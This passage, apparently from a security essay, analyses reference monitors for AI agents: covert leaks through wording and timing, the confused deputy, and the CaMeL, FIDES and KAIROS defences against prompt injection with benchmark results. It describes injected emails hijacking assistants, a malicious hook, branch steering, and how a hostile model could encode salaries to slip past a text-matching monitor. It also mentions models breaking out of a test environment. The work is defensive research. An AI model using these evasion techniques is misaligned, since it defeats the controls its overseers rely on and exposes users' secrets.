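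The zeros apply to the programs that Metere wrote. When those programs varied their wording, they used a few kinds of alternative, such as synonyms, that the monitor can standardise. A model writing a letter also chooses what to mention and in what order. To address those choices, the monitor can have a second language model rephrase the whole message, but Metere did not include this in the measurements, and the message goes out unchanged if the second model is unavailable. The office also has to trust the second model. Even perfect rephrasing keeps the meaning, so the first model could still pass on information by choosing Thursday or Friday. Metere accepts that one bit always remains, because the agent can choose whether to send a message at all.

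Ordinary prose causes a similar problem for the allowance. The estimate relies on signs such as long random-looking strings, but a reply chosen from 1,024 normal wordings can carry 10 bits of a secret without showing any of those signs. To be safe, the monitor would have to count every reply as leaking as much as its choice of wording could carry. At 10 bits per reply, an assistant that must never leak a whole key could send a supplier only 25 replies in total.

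An allowance that refills is more practical, but it only slows the leak. At 10 bits a day, a 256-bit key would leak in 26 days. If an office changed its keys every week, it would lose at most about 70 bits of any one key to each destination, and a thief would have to guess the rest. This doesn't protect information such as salaries, which the office can't change every week.

### Defences against each kind of model

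A hijacked model is honest until it reads the injection, so the defender can act at that point. The fence does this well, with little disruption, for tasks that end with a report to the manager. For tasks that end with a letter, the assistant can read and answer the supplier's mail in a session that has never contained the salary file. To leak secrets through the wording of replies, an attacker must also explain the code to the model in the injected text and receive the replies. Exact approval by the manager helps less here. It stops extra messages, but if the hijacked model drafted the text, the manager approves the wording without knowing what the choice of words might mean.

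A hostile model needs no injection, so withdrawing tools at the first untrusted read may come too late, and the fence theorem does not apply. The monitor has to withdraw the mail tool before the model reads its first secret, which is the two-state rule of "no mail after reading the salary file". If the office cannot accept that, it can return to Lampson's masking and choose the words itself. If the model can only pick from four standard letters, each choice conveys at most two bits, so leaking a 256-bit key would take at least 128 letters. The model can still signal through the timing of its letters unless the monitor releases them on a fixed schedule.

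Both measures are unnecessary if the model that writes to suppliers never has access to the salaries. The office could use one assistant for payroll, which cannot send mail, and another for correspondence. It would then have to make sure that the payroll assistant could not leave salary information where the other would read it, whether in a note or even in the name of a file.

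## Can a monitor tell whose instructions the model is following?

A monitor checks each request against the access matrix row for the subject making it. This works if the request reflects what that subject, or the person it works for, wants. The office assistant works for the manager, but it also reads text from anyone who writes to the office, and the monitor checks every resulting request against the assistant's row, whoever's text led to it. Denying the assistant that handles the mail access to the salary file limits what an outsider can obtain, but the outsider may still be able to direct that assistant.

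### The confused deputy

Operating systems had this problem long before language models existed. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Its users could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics about how people used the programming language and stored them in a file called STAT in SYSX, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in that directory. SYSX also contained BILL, the company's billing file.

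One user learned the name of the billing file, BILL, and gave it to the compiler as the place to write debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system confirmed the compiler's licence and allowed it, so the debugging output overwrote the billing information. The user had no right to change BILL, but the operating system had checked only the compiler's rights.

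Hardy found no good place to add a check. The compiler's code was correct when it was written, before the name SYSX existed, and became wrong only when somebody granted the licence. Banning users from naming files in SYSX would have stopped people who had good reason to write there, and banning only BILL would have left other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare's rules for opening a file grew to include fourteen logical operators, and each change either created new security problems or broke legitimate programs.

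The problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources. It was supposed to use the user's authority for debugging output and its own for statistics, but it had no way to indicate which one a request relied on. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between them, but some programs turned out to need more than two authorities. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify an object and permit the holder to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for STAT, and the user would pass it another for the debugging file. A user without access to BILL could not pass a capability for it.

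In 1972 Anderson complained about operating-system services that usually could not identify their callers. Those services were deputies of the same kind. Running the compiler with only its user's authority, as the panel wanted for those services, would have protected BILL. But the compiler could not then have recorded its statistics, because STAT also had to be protected from users.

### An authorised request from the wrong author

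The contact list prevented the assistant from sending the salary file to a stranger who asked for it by email. Suppose the same email comes from a supplier who is on the list. The matrix lets the assistant read the file and send mail to a contact, so the monitor allows both requests. The assistant is authorised to make these requests, but the supplier behind them is not. Hempel and colleagues therefore describe a hijacked agent as a confused deputy. A sandbox alone does not help, because the agent stays within the permissions the sandbox gives it.

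Hardy's remedies do not carry over directly. A programmer could find the compiler code that wrote statistics and the code that wrote debugging output and attach the right authority to each, but a language model has no such separate code because it receives the manager's request and the supplier's email together as text. If the harness prompted the model to state whose authority it was using, the email could contain an instruction to answer "the manager's". Capabilities alone would not help either, because the model would still choose which one to use. The monitor needs a distinction it can check without relying on the model's account, and designers have had to rebuild the agent to provide one.

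### Separating the planner from the reader

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed using two language models. A privileged model receives the user's request and has access to tools, while a quarantined model without tools reads untrusted text. The harness stores the quarantined model's answers under names such as "$email-summary-1", and the privileged model handles only the names. It can have the harness display the summary without reading it. Text injected into an email can therefore corrupt the summary but cannot trigger a tool call.

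Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) identified a gap in this pattern in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a paper from Google DeepMind. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. The meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the document's name. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to extract the address from the notes. If an attacker has added text to the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address. The assistant then carries out the steps the user wanted but sends the document to the attacker.

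### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues built a system called CaMeL to close this gap. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with an example that fits the office with small changes. The manager asks the assistant to find a supplier's address in the latest email and confirm Thursday's delivery. The planner, which is the privileged model, receives this request and nothing else. It writes the whole program before anything opens the email:

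```
email = get_last_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the supplier's address", email)
send_email(to=address, body="Thursday is fine.")
```

The program is written in a restricted form of Python because language models already write Python well. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time. At the second line, the interpreter passes the email to the quarantined model, which must return something in the form of an email address.

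The interpreter also tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. CaMeL's developers call these tags capabilities, but the tags describe data, whereas Hardy's capabilities grant access.

| Value | Origin | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| "Thursday is fine." | The program, which the planner wrote from the manager's request | Yes |
| `email` | A message from outside the office | No |
| `address` | The quarantined model's answer about `email` | No, because it derives from `email` |

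Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. Reading the latest email is always permitted, but sending mail requires a trusted recipient. The message can go out if the manager's policy already lists the address as known. Otherwise the address fails the check, and the system can ask the manager to approve it.

Suppose the supplier's email also asks for the salary file. The quarantined model may follow that instruction, but it can return only an address, and the program has no step that opens the file. The request therefore fails, although the access matrix would have allowed it. The monitor doesn't have to determine whose instructions the model is following, because only the manager's request could influence the choice of steps.

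The design can also limit what the model's provider receives, which is normally everything an agent reads. CaMeL's planner receives only the manager's request. Extracting an address is easier than planning, so a small quarantined model on the office's own computer might be enough, and the office would not have to send the mail to the provider.

The interpreter is part of the monitor, so the 1972 panel would have wanted it to be possible to analyze it completely. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) objects that even restricted Python has features, such as exceptions that redirect a program, that make it hard to guarantee anything about how information flows. It recommends a small purpose-built language with simple conditions and loops that are guaranteed to end.

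Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Ray also used. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), two injections succeeded in their evaluation. In one, the user had told the agent to make a payment as a document directed, which CaMeL's threat model excludes. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark's text matching counted this as an attack. When Hempel and colleagues reran CaMeL with GPT-4.1, it completed 38.0 percent of harmless tasks, against 82.7 percent for an undefended agent. In a rerun reported in *SecureClaw* (2026), it completed 29 of 97. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), however, describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of agents without it.

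### FIDES

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a Microsoft system whose planner chooses one action at a time, as an ordinary agent does. Each message, tool result and stored value carries a label with two parts. The integrity part is T for trusted or U for untrusted, and the confidentiality part is the set of people who may read the data. When data from two sources mix, the labels combine as follows:

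(*i*₁, *R*₁) ⊔ (*i*₂, *R*₂) = (*i*₁ ⊔ *i*₂, *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂), where T ⊔ U = U.

A text based on two sources is trusted only if both sources are, and only people allowed to read both may read it. For example, if the manager and the bookkeeper may read the salary file, and the manager and a supplier may read an email, only the manager may read a text based on both.

The policy engine applies two main rules. A tool call with serious consequences needs a trusted label, and a call that sends data to a set of recipients *C* needs *C* ⊆ *R*, where *R* is the set of permitted readers.

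Tether uses similar labels for files and for the agent as a whole. Such labels soon become restrictive, because nobody can trace which parts of a conversation influenced a language model's answer. Once the conversation includes one untrusted email, every later decision counts as untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing any tool result that has a stricter label than the conversation in a variable and giving the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the name to another tool, so the decision to send a message can stay trusted even if the message contains untrusted text.

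Sometimes the planner needs to know what a variable contains. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting:

1. The planner calls the mail tool, and the harness hides the emails in a variable.
2. The planner has a quarantined model check the emails for a meeting request, and allows it to answer only yes or no.
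3. The planner opens the variable that holds this answer.
4. If the answer is yes, the planner has the quarantined model extract the date, time and participants into another variable.
5. The planner passes that variable to the calendar tool without opening it.

The third step adds one untrusted bit to the conversation. FIDES labels can include the form of an answer, so a policy can accept a yes or no where it would reject free text. An attacker who controls an email can cause a false event or prevent a real one, but is unlikely to fit an instruction to send mail into a single bit.

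The researchers left restricted answers out of their AgentDojo tests because most of the tasks didn't need them. They used GPT-4o for both models and averaged five runs. After they removed cases they considered harmless or wrongly scored, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent. FIDES without its policy checks allowed 21, because its planner could read an untrusted variable and continue. With the checks, it allowed none, although AgentDojo's own scoring counted three.

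The table shows the percentage of harmless tasks that each agent completed in the benchmark's four settings.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The averages across the four settings are 84, 42 and 50 percent, so hiding data recovered 8 of the 42 points lost to the checks. Costa and colleagues expect better models to narrow the gap, and they have some evidence. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks. FIDES with o1 also came within 6.3 points of an ordinary agent, but they had turned off the policy checks for that comparison, so it leaves out the effect of refusals.

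The labels were also unusually good, because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. An office has no list of the attacks it will face. The researchers acknowledge that real labels may have to be guessed, for instance by using an email's addresses to infer who may read it.

### The planner inside the trusted computing base

Both designs protect the planner from injected text, but they rely on it to serve the user. Costa and colleagues trust the language models as well as the user's messages. Dongol's guarantee of relative security likewise does not cover an untrusted planner. By Wagner's test, the planner is part of the TCB, although nobody can verify a neural network of that size.

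In CaMeL, the planner writes the program, and the interpreter treats the words and addresses in that program as the manager's own. A hostile planner could therefore tell a supplier, without any prompt injection, that Thursday's delivery is cancelled, and the tags would show nothing wrong.

The tags on secrets still partly restrain the planner. If only the manager may read the salary file, the interpreter will not mail its contents to a supplier, whoever wrote the program. But the planner could write a program that sends one of two harmless sentences depending on whether a salary exceeds some amount. Dongol described this one-bit leak, and tags like those in CaMeL's normal mode do not stop it. CaMeL's strict mode is designed to prevent it by tagging values with the conditions that led to them.

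FIDES does not track leaks through branches. Costa and colleagues argue that tracking them would forbid almost any publicly visible action after the agent has read a secret. Their choice is reasonable against an outside attacker, who depends on the user's task happening to contain a useful branch, but much less so against a hostile planner, which can choose the branches itself.

By contrast, both designs keep the quarantined model away from the tools whether or not it is honest, so a hostile quarantined model can only return false answers, just as a hijacked one can.

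### False answers from untrusted text

False answers from the quarantined model can do harm even when the planner is honest. Costa and colleagues point out that an email could instruct the quarantined model to produce an empty summary. A policy could require every part of an outgoing message to be trusted, but that would also stop the assistant from sending accurate summaries of outside mail.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) shows how false answers can also steer a plan. The paper adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Plans for web tasks usually include a step for dismissing cookie notices. An attacker can place a fake notice inside an advertisement, and the model that reads the screen reports the notice's position. The agent clicks there and lands on the attacker's site. The paper calls this branch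 steering, because the attacker adds no steps but influences which of the planned ones the agent takes.

CaMeL's policies are hard to apply to clicks. A policy can refer to the recipient of an email, but a click at a given position might log in, delete a file or open an advertisement. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screenshot with the web page's underlying code, and using a second model as a check. They also designed attacks to expose the limits of each method, and they expect any defence against false answers in this setting to be probabilistic.

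Debenedetti and colleagues do not claim to have solved prompt injection. In the passage Willison quotes, they acknowledge that users have to write and maintain the policies, and that people who must approve too many actions grow tired of checking them. If the manager approves an unfamiliar address without checking it, the thief in the example of Bob's document still succeeds.

### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

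Some requests give untrusted text control of the agent by design. One AgentDojo task tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. When *The LLMbda Calculus* reran CaMeL on this task without policy checks, the planner never read the file. It wrote a loop that took each instruction from the file and called the matching tool, so the file determined what the agent did.

Costa and colleagues call a task data-dependent if the right sequence of actions depends on what the agent finds. In the office, "Deal with today's mail" would be such a task. By their count, data-dependent tasks make up 5 percent of AgentDojo's workspace tasks but about 43 percent of its banking and Slack tasks. Hempel and colleagues left CaMeL out of a test on open-ended tasks because CaMeL fixes its program before the work begins.

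Foerster and colleagues reply that a planner can often foresee the possibilities and write a branch for each. Their plans averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo, and any given run skipped about half of the steps because they were alternatives. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the agent kept up to 57 percent of the performance of leading models working without the separation. Advance planning can therefore work in a setting that seemed to rule it out, but the plans are much longer and the agent loses much of the performance.

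FIDES can adjust its plan as it goes, but the planner may act without facts that the harness has hidden. One banking task was to change the user's password if the account showed a suspicious transaction. The planner could read the amounts and dates, but the descriptions were hidden in variables. It treated a large payment as suspicious and changed the password without opening any of the descriptions, so its decision was a guess. The benchmark still scored this as a success, and the action broke no rule.

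*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that applying CaMeL separately to each agent in a group substantially reduced the number of completed tasks, and that extending it across the group usually reduced the number a little further.

Another reply is to accept the restriction. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper by researchers from organisations including IBM, Google and Microsoft, who recommend several designs of this sort. They acknowledge that the designs prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks, but consider the security worth that loss. This trade-off suits an office that mostly wants its assistant to confirm deliveries, since somebody can plan that job in advance. It is much less suitable for a manager who wants the assistant to handle the whole mailbox unsupervised.

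## Can a monitor recognise harm done through permitted actions?

Fixing the plan in advance stops a stranger from adding steps to the assistant's work, but the steps the manager wanted can also do harm. Suppose the office calculates its invoices with a small script, and the manager lets the assistant edit that file to make the script run faster. The monitor allows the edit even if the new version also leaves one customer's orders off the bill. Or suppose the manager asks which of two suppliers is cheaper, and the assistant names the more expensive one. The monitor allows that answer too, because it can't distinguish false text from true text sent to the manager's screen.

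The 1972 panel knew that its monitor was, in Anderson's words, "not a model of secure computing". It wanted designers to write the model first, setting out what people would use the system for, who could reach it, what threat it faced and what each user was authorised to do. For the Air Force, the panel suggested a model in which malicious users were the threat, uncleared users could reach the machine, and people used it for general programming with data from unclassified to top secret.

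### System Z

The military rules against reading up and writing down were the most carefully studied security model. In *Reasoning About Security Models* (1987), McLean used an imaginary computer called System Z to show that these rules still left out something important.

Under Bell and LaPadula's definition, a state of the system is secure if every access then in progress obeys the rules, and a system is secure if it only ever passes through secure states. System Z starts in a secure state and has one kind of action. Whenever a subject requests access to an object, the system does three things:

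1. It lowers every subject and every object to the lowest security level.
2. It enters the requested permission in the access matrix.
3. It grants the access.

Suppose an uncleared clerk asks System Z to let them read a top secret plan. After the request, the clerk and the plan are both unclassified and the access matrix permits the reading, so nobody is reading above their clearance. Every later state is secure for the same reason, so System Z meets the definition of security even though anybody can read everything.

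The theorem that a secure system stays secure does not reveal this, because it assumes that the definition of a secure state is correct. McLean showed earlier that a theorem of the same form holds for rules that let subjects read up or write down.

McLean tried adding conditions on the steps, such as forbidding a step that grants access from also changing a security level. That condition rules out System Z, but McLean admitted that it was still too lenient, since a subject could lower a file's level while nobody had the file open and read it afterwards. Some defenders of the original model replied that it had always implied fixed levels. McLean pointed out that one of Bell and LaPadula's own example rules changed levels, and that a system with fixed levels would be too restrictive to use. McLean suspected that no single definition of security exists, and recommended writing one for each application,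 where people's intuitions are more reliable.

Bell, in *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security*, answered that the model covered three desirable properties and had never been presented as covering every desirable property. Anyone who disliked System Z could add a rule against it. Bell also described a machine that needs System Z's behaviour. Soldiers observing the enemy from forward positions might carry a computer that, when they are about to be captured, destroys its secrets by overwriting every file and then marking them all unclassified. The model leaves out what a program writes into a file, so this machine and System Z look the same in it. Bell thought an analyst who found such a rule in a design should ask the designer, "Is that what you meant?"

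McLean and Bell disagreed about whether the model was inadequate, but Bell's example strengthens McLean's practical point. The same permitted step protects secrets on one machine and exposes them on the other, and only someone who knows what each machine is for can tell the two cases apart. If the office assistant could add names to the contact list, the office would have its own System Z, because the assistant could add a new recipient and then send them mail without breaking the rule that mail goes only to contacts.

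### Writing rules for SELinux

Even a policy with no logical flaws has to let people work. In December 2000, the NSA released SELinux, a Linux extension whose rules administrators can write. *Have You Driven an SELinux Lately?* (Morris, 2008) describes how long it took to produce rules that ordinary users could tolerate.

Fedora Core 2, a version of Linux released in May 2004, was the first operating system with official SELinux support. Its policy came largely from the NSA's example and volunteers' contributions, and it made many applications fail unexpectedly. Some of these failures exposed real programming errors, but most people considered the policy too strict. The next version, released that November, confined only critical applications, typically those that communicated over the network. This "targeted" policy was usable enough for the developers to switch it on by default. By April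 2008 they had written rules for several hundred applications.

The developers therefore gave up most of the coverage and restored it one program at a time. One of the tools they built lets an administrator run a program while SELinux records violations without blocking them, then turn the record into rules that permit the same actions. Morris recommends reviewing the new rules. If the program was already misbehaving, they permit the misbehaviour.

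An AI agent is harder to write rules for than most of these programs. A media player has the same job every day and never needs the password file, so a rule can block its access to that file. The office assistant's job changes with each request, so sending a contract to an outside lawyer may be exactly what the manager wants one day and a serious leak the next.

### KAIROS: containing the agent

KAIROS, the monitor that Hempel and colleagues built for coding agents, deals with this by separating confinement from authorisation. Confinement means nothing the agent does takes effect outside its virtual machine until the monitor releases it. Authorisation means the monitor releases only what it should. Hempel and colleagues guarantee confinement under stated assumptions but can only test authorisation.

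The harness, the tools and any scripts that the agent writes all run inside the virtual machine. Three channels lead out of it: one to the user's working folder, one to the network and one to the terminal where the user sets the task and reads the answer. On the file and network channels, the design gives three guarantees:

- every effect passes through the monitor;
- no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it;
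- an effect that the monitor refuses never becomes visible outside.

These hold even if the model is hostile and tries to mislead the monitor about its purposes. They depend on there being no fourth channel and on the host computer, the virtual machine software and the monitor working correctly. Hempel and colleagues also assume that the model's provider, which receives whatever the agent reads, does not cooperate with the attacker. They exclude escapes from the virtual machine, covert channels and any harm done by the agent's answer itself.

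### Release, refuse or defer

The operator writes a short authorisation policy that lists trusted sources, sensitive data and the destinations that may receive it. The monitor refuses any effect that a rule forbids outright. For other effects, it checks whether the values that control the effect, such as a recipient or a command, came from trusted sources, and whether the destination may receive the data.

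Let *K* be the set of values that the agent has received from trusted sources, *G* the steering values of an effect, ℓ the highest sensitivity level of the data it carries, and *c* the level that its destination may receive. If no rule forbids the effect, the monitor releases it when

*G* ⊆ *K* and ℓ ≤ *c*,

and defers it otherwise. The body of a message does not count as a steering value, because an honest summary of an email contains text from the email. If the manager's request names a supplier's address, the monitor releases a harmless note to it at once. If the address appears only in an incoming email, the monitor defers the note.

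The monitor cannot trace data through the model, so it compares text. An address counts as trusted if it matches one from a trusted source, ignoring differences in capitalisation and spacing. A message counts as sensitive if it contains a piece of text from a sensitive file.

What happens to a deferred effect depends on whether the agent can continue without it.

| Effect | While the decision is pending |
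|---|---|
| Changing or deleting a file | The monitor applies the change to a copy that only the agent can see |
| A request whose real answer the agent doesn't need | The monitor holds the request and gives the agent a stand-in reply |
| Fetching information that the agent needs | The agent waits, and the decision comes before the request goes out |

Like an edit automaton, KAIROS can thus withhold an action and release it later. Hempel and colleagues give an example in which Alice asks an agent to set up a software project. The agent follows an online guide by Eve, an attacker, who tells it to install a hook, a script that runs whenever somebody saves a new version of the project. Honest guides often recommend hooks too. Refusing them all would break ordinary work, but allowing this one would leave Eve's script in the project. KAIROS handles it as follows:

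1. The agent writes the hook. The instruction came from an untrusted guide, so the monitor defers the change and makes it only in the copy.
2. The agent continues and saves a version of the project, which runs the hook inside the virtual machine.
3. The hook tries to send Alice's private key to Eve, and the policy refuses.
4. A judge reviews the sequence and discards the hook, which never reaches Alice's real folder.

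When the monitor defers an effect, it also holds the steps that follow, because they may depend on that effect. If the judge approves, the monitor applies the changes and sends the held requests. If the judge refuses, the monitor discards both and tells the agent, because the model's context may still contain a stand-in reply for an action that never took effect. The prototype can keep only one such group open, so another doubtful effect forces an early decision.

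Waiting helps only if the harm appears in time. If a hook did nothing until the following week, the judge would see no suspicious behaviour and would have to recognise the danger from the script's text.

### The judge as a trusted subject

Hempel and colleagues call the judge a decision oracle, which can be a person, another policy engine or a language model. They used a separate language model without tools, and gave it the user's task, the policy, the deferred effects, the history and the relevant untrusted text. They told the model where each value came from instead of labelling the value "untrusted", because a language model tends to treat that label as a verdict. If the judge fails or gives an unreadable answer, the monitor refuses the effect.

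In KAIROS, a message can go to an untrusted address, or recognised secrets to an unapproved destination, only if the judge allows it. The judge has a role like that of trusted subjects in older systems, which were programs that designers exempted from the rule against writing data to a lower classification level. Bell recalls that trusted subjects arose because the original rule proved too simple for MITRE's prototype kernel.

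The judge has much less power than an exempt program, which could write anything to a lower level. The judge can only approve or reject effects that the agent has proposed and the policy has deferred, and it cannot override the policy's refusals. If a rule flatly forbids mailing the salary file, the judge cannot permit it, whatever arguments an email contains.

Hempel and colleagues leave the judge out of the trusted computing base (TCB) for confinement, because confinement does not depend on it. By Wagner's test, though, the judge belongs to the TCB for any rule whose exceptions it decides. Hempel and colleagues assume that the judge is benign but can make mistakes. In their main experiment, GPT-4.1 served as both agent and judge, which is reasonable against an outside attacker but a bad choice if the concern is that GPT-4.1 itself is hostile.

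### What the tests of KAIROS found

The main test used AgentDojo, which has 97 office-like tasks and 629 attack cases. The table shows the results with GPT-4.1 as the agent. Progent, one of the systems compared, restricts tool calls using rules that a language model derives from the task.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
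| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| KAIROS | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |

No attacks succeeded against KAIROS in the banking and workspace tasks, but 7.9 percent did in the travel tasks. Hempel and colleagues ran each configuration once, so KAIROS's small lead over the undefended agent on harmless tasks may be due to chance. The larger gain under attack may occur because an agent that follows an injection often abandons its task, and KAIROS prompts it to continue.

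Hempel and colleagues also tested a strict version that refused everything the policy would have deferred to the judge. Attack success did not change measurably, but the agent completed only 42.7 percent of harmless tasks. In these tests, then, the security came from the policy, and the judge let the agent complete more harmless tasks. When there was no attack, the policy released 83 percent of effects by itself, and the judge approved all but one of the rest. A person in the judge's place would have approved almost everything, which is poor training for spotting the rare effect that should be refused.

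Weak judges mostly erred by blocking too much. In a smaller test on the banking tasks, replacing a 27-billion-parameter judge with a 9-billion-parameter one let through no more attacks with two of the three agents and slightly more with the third. Those two agents' completion rates on harmless tasks fell by about 12 percentage points.

To rank the defences, Hempel and colleagues multiplied the share of harmless tasks completed by the share of attacks that failed:

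KAIROS: 0.851 × (1 − 0.027) = 0.828

CaMeL: 0.380 × (1 − 0.002) = 0.379.

By this measure, an agent that completed every task but let half of all attacks succeed would score 0.5, higher than CaMeL. An office that could lose far more from one leak than from many unfinished tasks should give more weight to stopping attacks. The test also put CaMeL at a disadvantage, because nobody was there to approve the actions it blocked. But CaMeL requires a purpose-built harness, whereas KAIROS can wrap a closed-source agent without changing it.

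The researchers then tried 60 open-ended tasks from a benchmark called AgentDyn. With KAIROS, 1.7 percent of attacks succeeded, compared with 37.8 percent without a defence, and the agent completed almost as many tasks as usual when it was not under attack. Under attack, however, it completed only 37.1 percent of tasks, compared with 55.5 percent for an undefended agent, because later steps often needed something that the monitor was holding. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90 percent of their usual success rate, and those that continued past two or more kept 62 percent.

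A third benchmark, AutoDojo, uses a language model to rewrite each injection over six rounds to try to get it past the defence. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini as the agent, 8.8 percent of these attacks succeeded against KAIROS, compared with 52.4 percent when there was no defence. The attacks that got past KAIROS targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the judge treated the document's instructions as the user's. The attacker could observe only whether an attack had worked. An attacker who could study the judge would probably succeed more often, so 8.8 percent is a lower bound.

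All three benchmarks simulate their tools in memory, so they did not test any agent against the virtual machine's boundary. An adapter sent the monitor each simulated tool call as an event, with the tool's name and arguments. At the real boundary, the monitor receives only file operations and network requests, which reveal less about the purpose of an action. The results therefore cover only the policy, the holding of effects and the judge. The researchers measured the real boundary's speed, about two milliseconds per operation, but not its resistance to attack. The benchmarks also contain no attacks built from steps that each look legitimate, which are the attacks deferral is mainly meant to catch. Eve's hook illustrates the design but is not one of the measured results.

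### What still gets through

The text matching works only if the agent doesn't disguise what it is sending. Hempel and colleagues assume that a hijacked agent won't do this, but accept that a hostile one might. A hostile assistant could write the salaries in a simple code and mail them to a contact the manager had named. The address would be trusted and no sensitive text would match, so the monitor would release the message without consulting the judge. The message would still have passed through the monitor, so in that sense confinement would hold.

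The sabotaged invoice script would probably get through in the same way. The manager named the file, and the working folder may hold any data, so the policy gives no grounds to defer the edit. The false answer about suppliers would leave through the terminal channel, where the monitor holds nothing back. Sistla and colleagues, who built Tether, found a similar limit beyond KAIROS, judging that roughly a quarter of the recorded agent sessions they examined were beyond the reach of any formal monitor.

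A judge could review every edit and answer instead of only the deferred ones. But it would need to understand invoicing well enough to notice the missing orders and have the price lists to check the advice, so it would be repeating much of the assistant's work.

### Defining harm with a model of the world

An access rule describes requests, but people care about what happens as a result. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed giving guarantees about results. Their approach has three parts:

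- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it does not.

The invoice script shows how this could work on a small scale. The world model would describe how orders become bills, and the specification would require every order to appear on exactly one bill. If the new script dropped a customer's orders, there could be no valid proof that it met the specification. Somebody would have to write this short specification, but it would catch the omission whether the model was hijacked, hostile or careless.

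Harmful advice is much harder to recognise. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give it. Whether advice does harm can depend on many facts about the person and the situation. The specification could instead forbid advice that the model believes is harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases.

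A more general objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe in the model for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in 10,000, this gives 90 percent for 1,000 steps but only 37 percent for 10,000. The guarantee therefore weakens quickly for long-running agents, and the proof does not establish the value of ε.

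They also argue that an AI system able to endanger humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, and that sufficiently accurate models of the world must therefore be possible. This shows at most that some system could make good predictions, not that people could inspect the model behind them. The verifier also has a harder job than the attacker, because it has to account for everything that could go wrong, while an attacker needs only one plan that works.

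Their best reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes its assumptions explicit. Bell defended the military model in much the same way. An explicit assumption can still be false, but other people can find and correct it.

Human behaviour is a particular difficulty because it might be impossible to build a model of people that is both accurate and readable. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of things people might do and requiring safety in every case. That suits a machine that must not hit a pedestrian, whichever way the pedestrian walks, but it suits advice badly. If the model allows for anything the manager might do after reading an answer, hardly any answer is provably safe. If the model includes only cases where the manager checks the price lists first, the guarantee fails whenever the manager doesn't.

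The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice, Dalrymple's Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has since changed direction. Its Technical Area 2 was meant to develop a general-purpose method for producing AI systems with such guarantees. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists all of Technical Area 2 as cancelled in a "strategic pivot". In a November 2025 interview, ARIA (2025) connected the change to the last four or five leading AI models, which had exceeded expectations. The programme turned to its mathematical tools instead, and ARIA expects to apply them first to cybersecurity and microelectronics. In those fields, the "world" is largely a program or a chip, which engineers already know how to specify.

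Other researchers still hope to learn the world model automatically. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that improve a predictive model as they act, while building a simpler symbolic version that software can analyse. It cites earlier work that measured the error such simplification introduces. Even with a model that software can check, somebody still has to define harm in that model's terms.

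### Better policies or better aims?

One response to all these gaps is to write better policies, and the history gives it some support. Bell could exclude System Z with one more rule, and SELinux at first broke ordinary programs but later covered several hundred of them. Writing policies is also getting faster now that language models can draft and revise the rules, as one did for Tether. A good rule also works against any model, whatever its aims.

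Somebody has to think of a harm before writing a rule against it. Bell and LaPadula's model was a few pages of mathematics, and experts had studied it for more than a decade before McLean published System Z. People writing SELinux's rules could learn from programs that visibly broke, but a hostile model would look for harms that the rules omit and would have good reason to avoid visible failures.

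The opposing view is that only a model with good aims can close such gaps. This is hard to dispute in one respect, because a manager who acts on a model's advice without checking it has already put the model in the TCB for that purpose. But nobody has a dependable way to establish a model's aims, since a hostile model may recognise a test and behave well in it. Good aims are also not enough, because an honest model can still follow an injected instruction or make a mistake, and the models that broke out of OpenAI's test environment were trying to complete their tests.

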